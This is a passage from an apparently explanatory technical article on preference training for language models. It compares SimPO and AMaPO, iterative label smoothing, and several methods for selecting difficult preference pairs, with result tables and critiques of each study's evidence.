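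| Starting model | Test pairs like the training pairs: SimPO | AMaPO | New prompts and responses: SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 78.0% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 78.1% | 77.3% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 81.4% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% | 94.3% |

AMaPO wins two of the four comparisons on familiar pairs and all four on new ones, though the gain is large only for Mistral. The instruct models score higher on the new pairs than on the familiar ones, which suggests that the new pairs are easier. The difference in scores between the two kinds of pair is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

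The method may do more against shortcuts than against memorisation. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the better response has the worse style. The Llama base model scored 15.0% on these pairs with DPO, 23.3% with SimPO and 25.4% with AMaPO. All three resulting models still preferred the response with the better style in most of these pairs.

### Letting the labels move

Iterative Data Smoothing changes the labels themselves during training. It starts with the original labels, each equal to 1 for the chosen response. After each epoch, every label $y$ moves towards the model's current prediction:

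$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,y + b\,\sigma(m)$$

The model then trains for another epoch on the new labels. Zhu and colleagues set $b$ to 0.7 in their language-model experiments. Here is the first update for three invented pairs.

| Pair | Margin after epoch 1 | Model's prediction | New label | New target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind, label fits the pattern | 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| Rare kind, little learned so far | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
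| Label contradicts the pattern | −1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

The common pair keeps a strong target. The rare pair's target drops from infinity to 0.8, so a single comparison can no longer push a score to an extreme. For the contradictory pair, the pull towards its original label falls from 0.73 to 0.22, a much larger reduction than label smoothing gives. This is useful if the label is wrong, but if the pair is a correct example of a rare exception, the method discards what the model needed to learn. The method would also soften labels that contradict a shortcut, because it corrects labels using the model's own predictions.

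The method still needs a stopping point. Zhu and colleagues model it with a pair of differential equations whose only resting point is a margin of zero and a label of one half, so under this model, training for long enough would erase every preference. Their guarantee covers a limited period in which well-covered comparisons have time to reach the right margin before their labels change much.

To test the method, they used prompts from HH-RLHF and a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They drew labels from its Bradley-Terry probabilities and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with data smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off.

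Test loss alone can't show whether the rankings improved or the model merely became less overconfident. Zhu and colleagues also found that restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped, which by itself helps keep a loss curve from rising.

They then trained a small language model against each reward model. The true reward eventually fell with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. This is stronger evidence of practical value, but the same ambiguity remains, because overconfident scores also weaken the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rescaling the ordinary reward model's scores before training the language model would show how much of the benefit came from better rankings.

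### Which pairs to keep

Developers can also remove the preference pairs that a model would have to memorise. Researchers disagree about which pairs those are and whether removing them helps.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop difficult pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half and measure its loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits, so every pair has three losses from models that did not train on it. They then train only on the pairs with the lowest average loss, which for UltraFeedback was half of the dataset. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16%. In tests with three sizes of Qwen model, the best share to keep rose from 64% of the pairs at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion.

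They argue that the difficult pairs are mostly not mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. That test can't settle the question, because if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) do almost the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They score each pair with a separate model already trained on preferences, then keep the 10% with the smallest DPO margins. They argue that pairs with margins near zero have larger gradients than pairs with large positive margins, so the model learns more from them. But they rank by signed margin, so the first pairs selected are those where the scoring model gives the rejected response a higher implicit reward than the preferred one.

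| Training data | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

These are the reward models' overall scores on RewardBench. Models trained on the selected pairs always scored higher than those trained on a random tenth of the data, so difficult pairs do contain useful information. But models trained on the full dataset scored higher than those trained on the selected pairs in three of four cases, and on Skywork the selection cut reasoning accuracy from 84% to 61%. The method requires much less training, but the table gives little evidence that the discarded pairs were harmful.

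Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, keep the difficult pairs, which they define as those whose two ratings are close, but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the other pairs, then uses ordinary fine-tuning to make the chosen responses of the difficult pairs more likely. A wrong label matters less in this second stage, because either response in a closely rated pair is a reasonable example to imitate.

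On AlpacaEval 2, their Llama-3-8B model had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Gao and colleagues' method. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, it scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. The results also depended heavily on the threshold for treating a pair as difficult. The best setting treated about 7,400 pairs as difficult. With about 30,000, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, the same as before preference training.

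A large reward gap between the two responses in a pair isn't always best either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained on pairs with different gaps. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with one two standard deviations below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%. This was about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst, even though the best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss. Pairs one standard deviation apart, with both responses above the mean, reached only 34.6%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model overfits on the extreme pairs. Those pairs may also be so easy to tell apart that they teach the model little about ordinary mistakes.

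Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions and different tests.

| Study | What makes a pair difficult | Use of difficult pairs | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss in models that did not train on it | Dropped | Win rate |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin in a separate trained model | Kept, and the rest dropped | RewardBench accuracy and win rate |
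| Pang and colleagues | Similar ratings | Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response | Win rate |
| Xiao and colleagues | Similar reward-model scores | Avoided when building pairs | Win rate |

Two responses with similar ratings can still be easy for a model to rank, for instance if the slightly better one is also longer. A model can also misrank a pair with a large rating gap because it has never seen that kind of prompt. Pang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' advice to drop pairs with high held-out loss. Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues disagree more directly, because both methods rank pairs by a DPO margin. Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data. When training on only a tenth of the pairs, there is little to gain from easy ones that all reflect the same rule, but if most of the pairs are kept, the hardest can be dropped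 without losing much variety.

Gao and colleagues' procedure nearly identifies memorised pairs, which none of these definitions does. Each of their three splits produces one model that trained on a given pair and one that did not. The difference between the two models' predictions is an estimate of the pair's counterfactual memorisation, and calculating it takes almost no extra computation. A developer could then drop the most heavily memorised pairs, drop an equal number at random in a second run, and compare the two resulting models on new prompts. The developer must not apply the same filter to the test pairs, because a model trained only on easy pairs will look best on a test set of only easy pairs.
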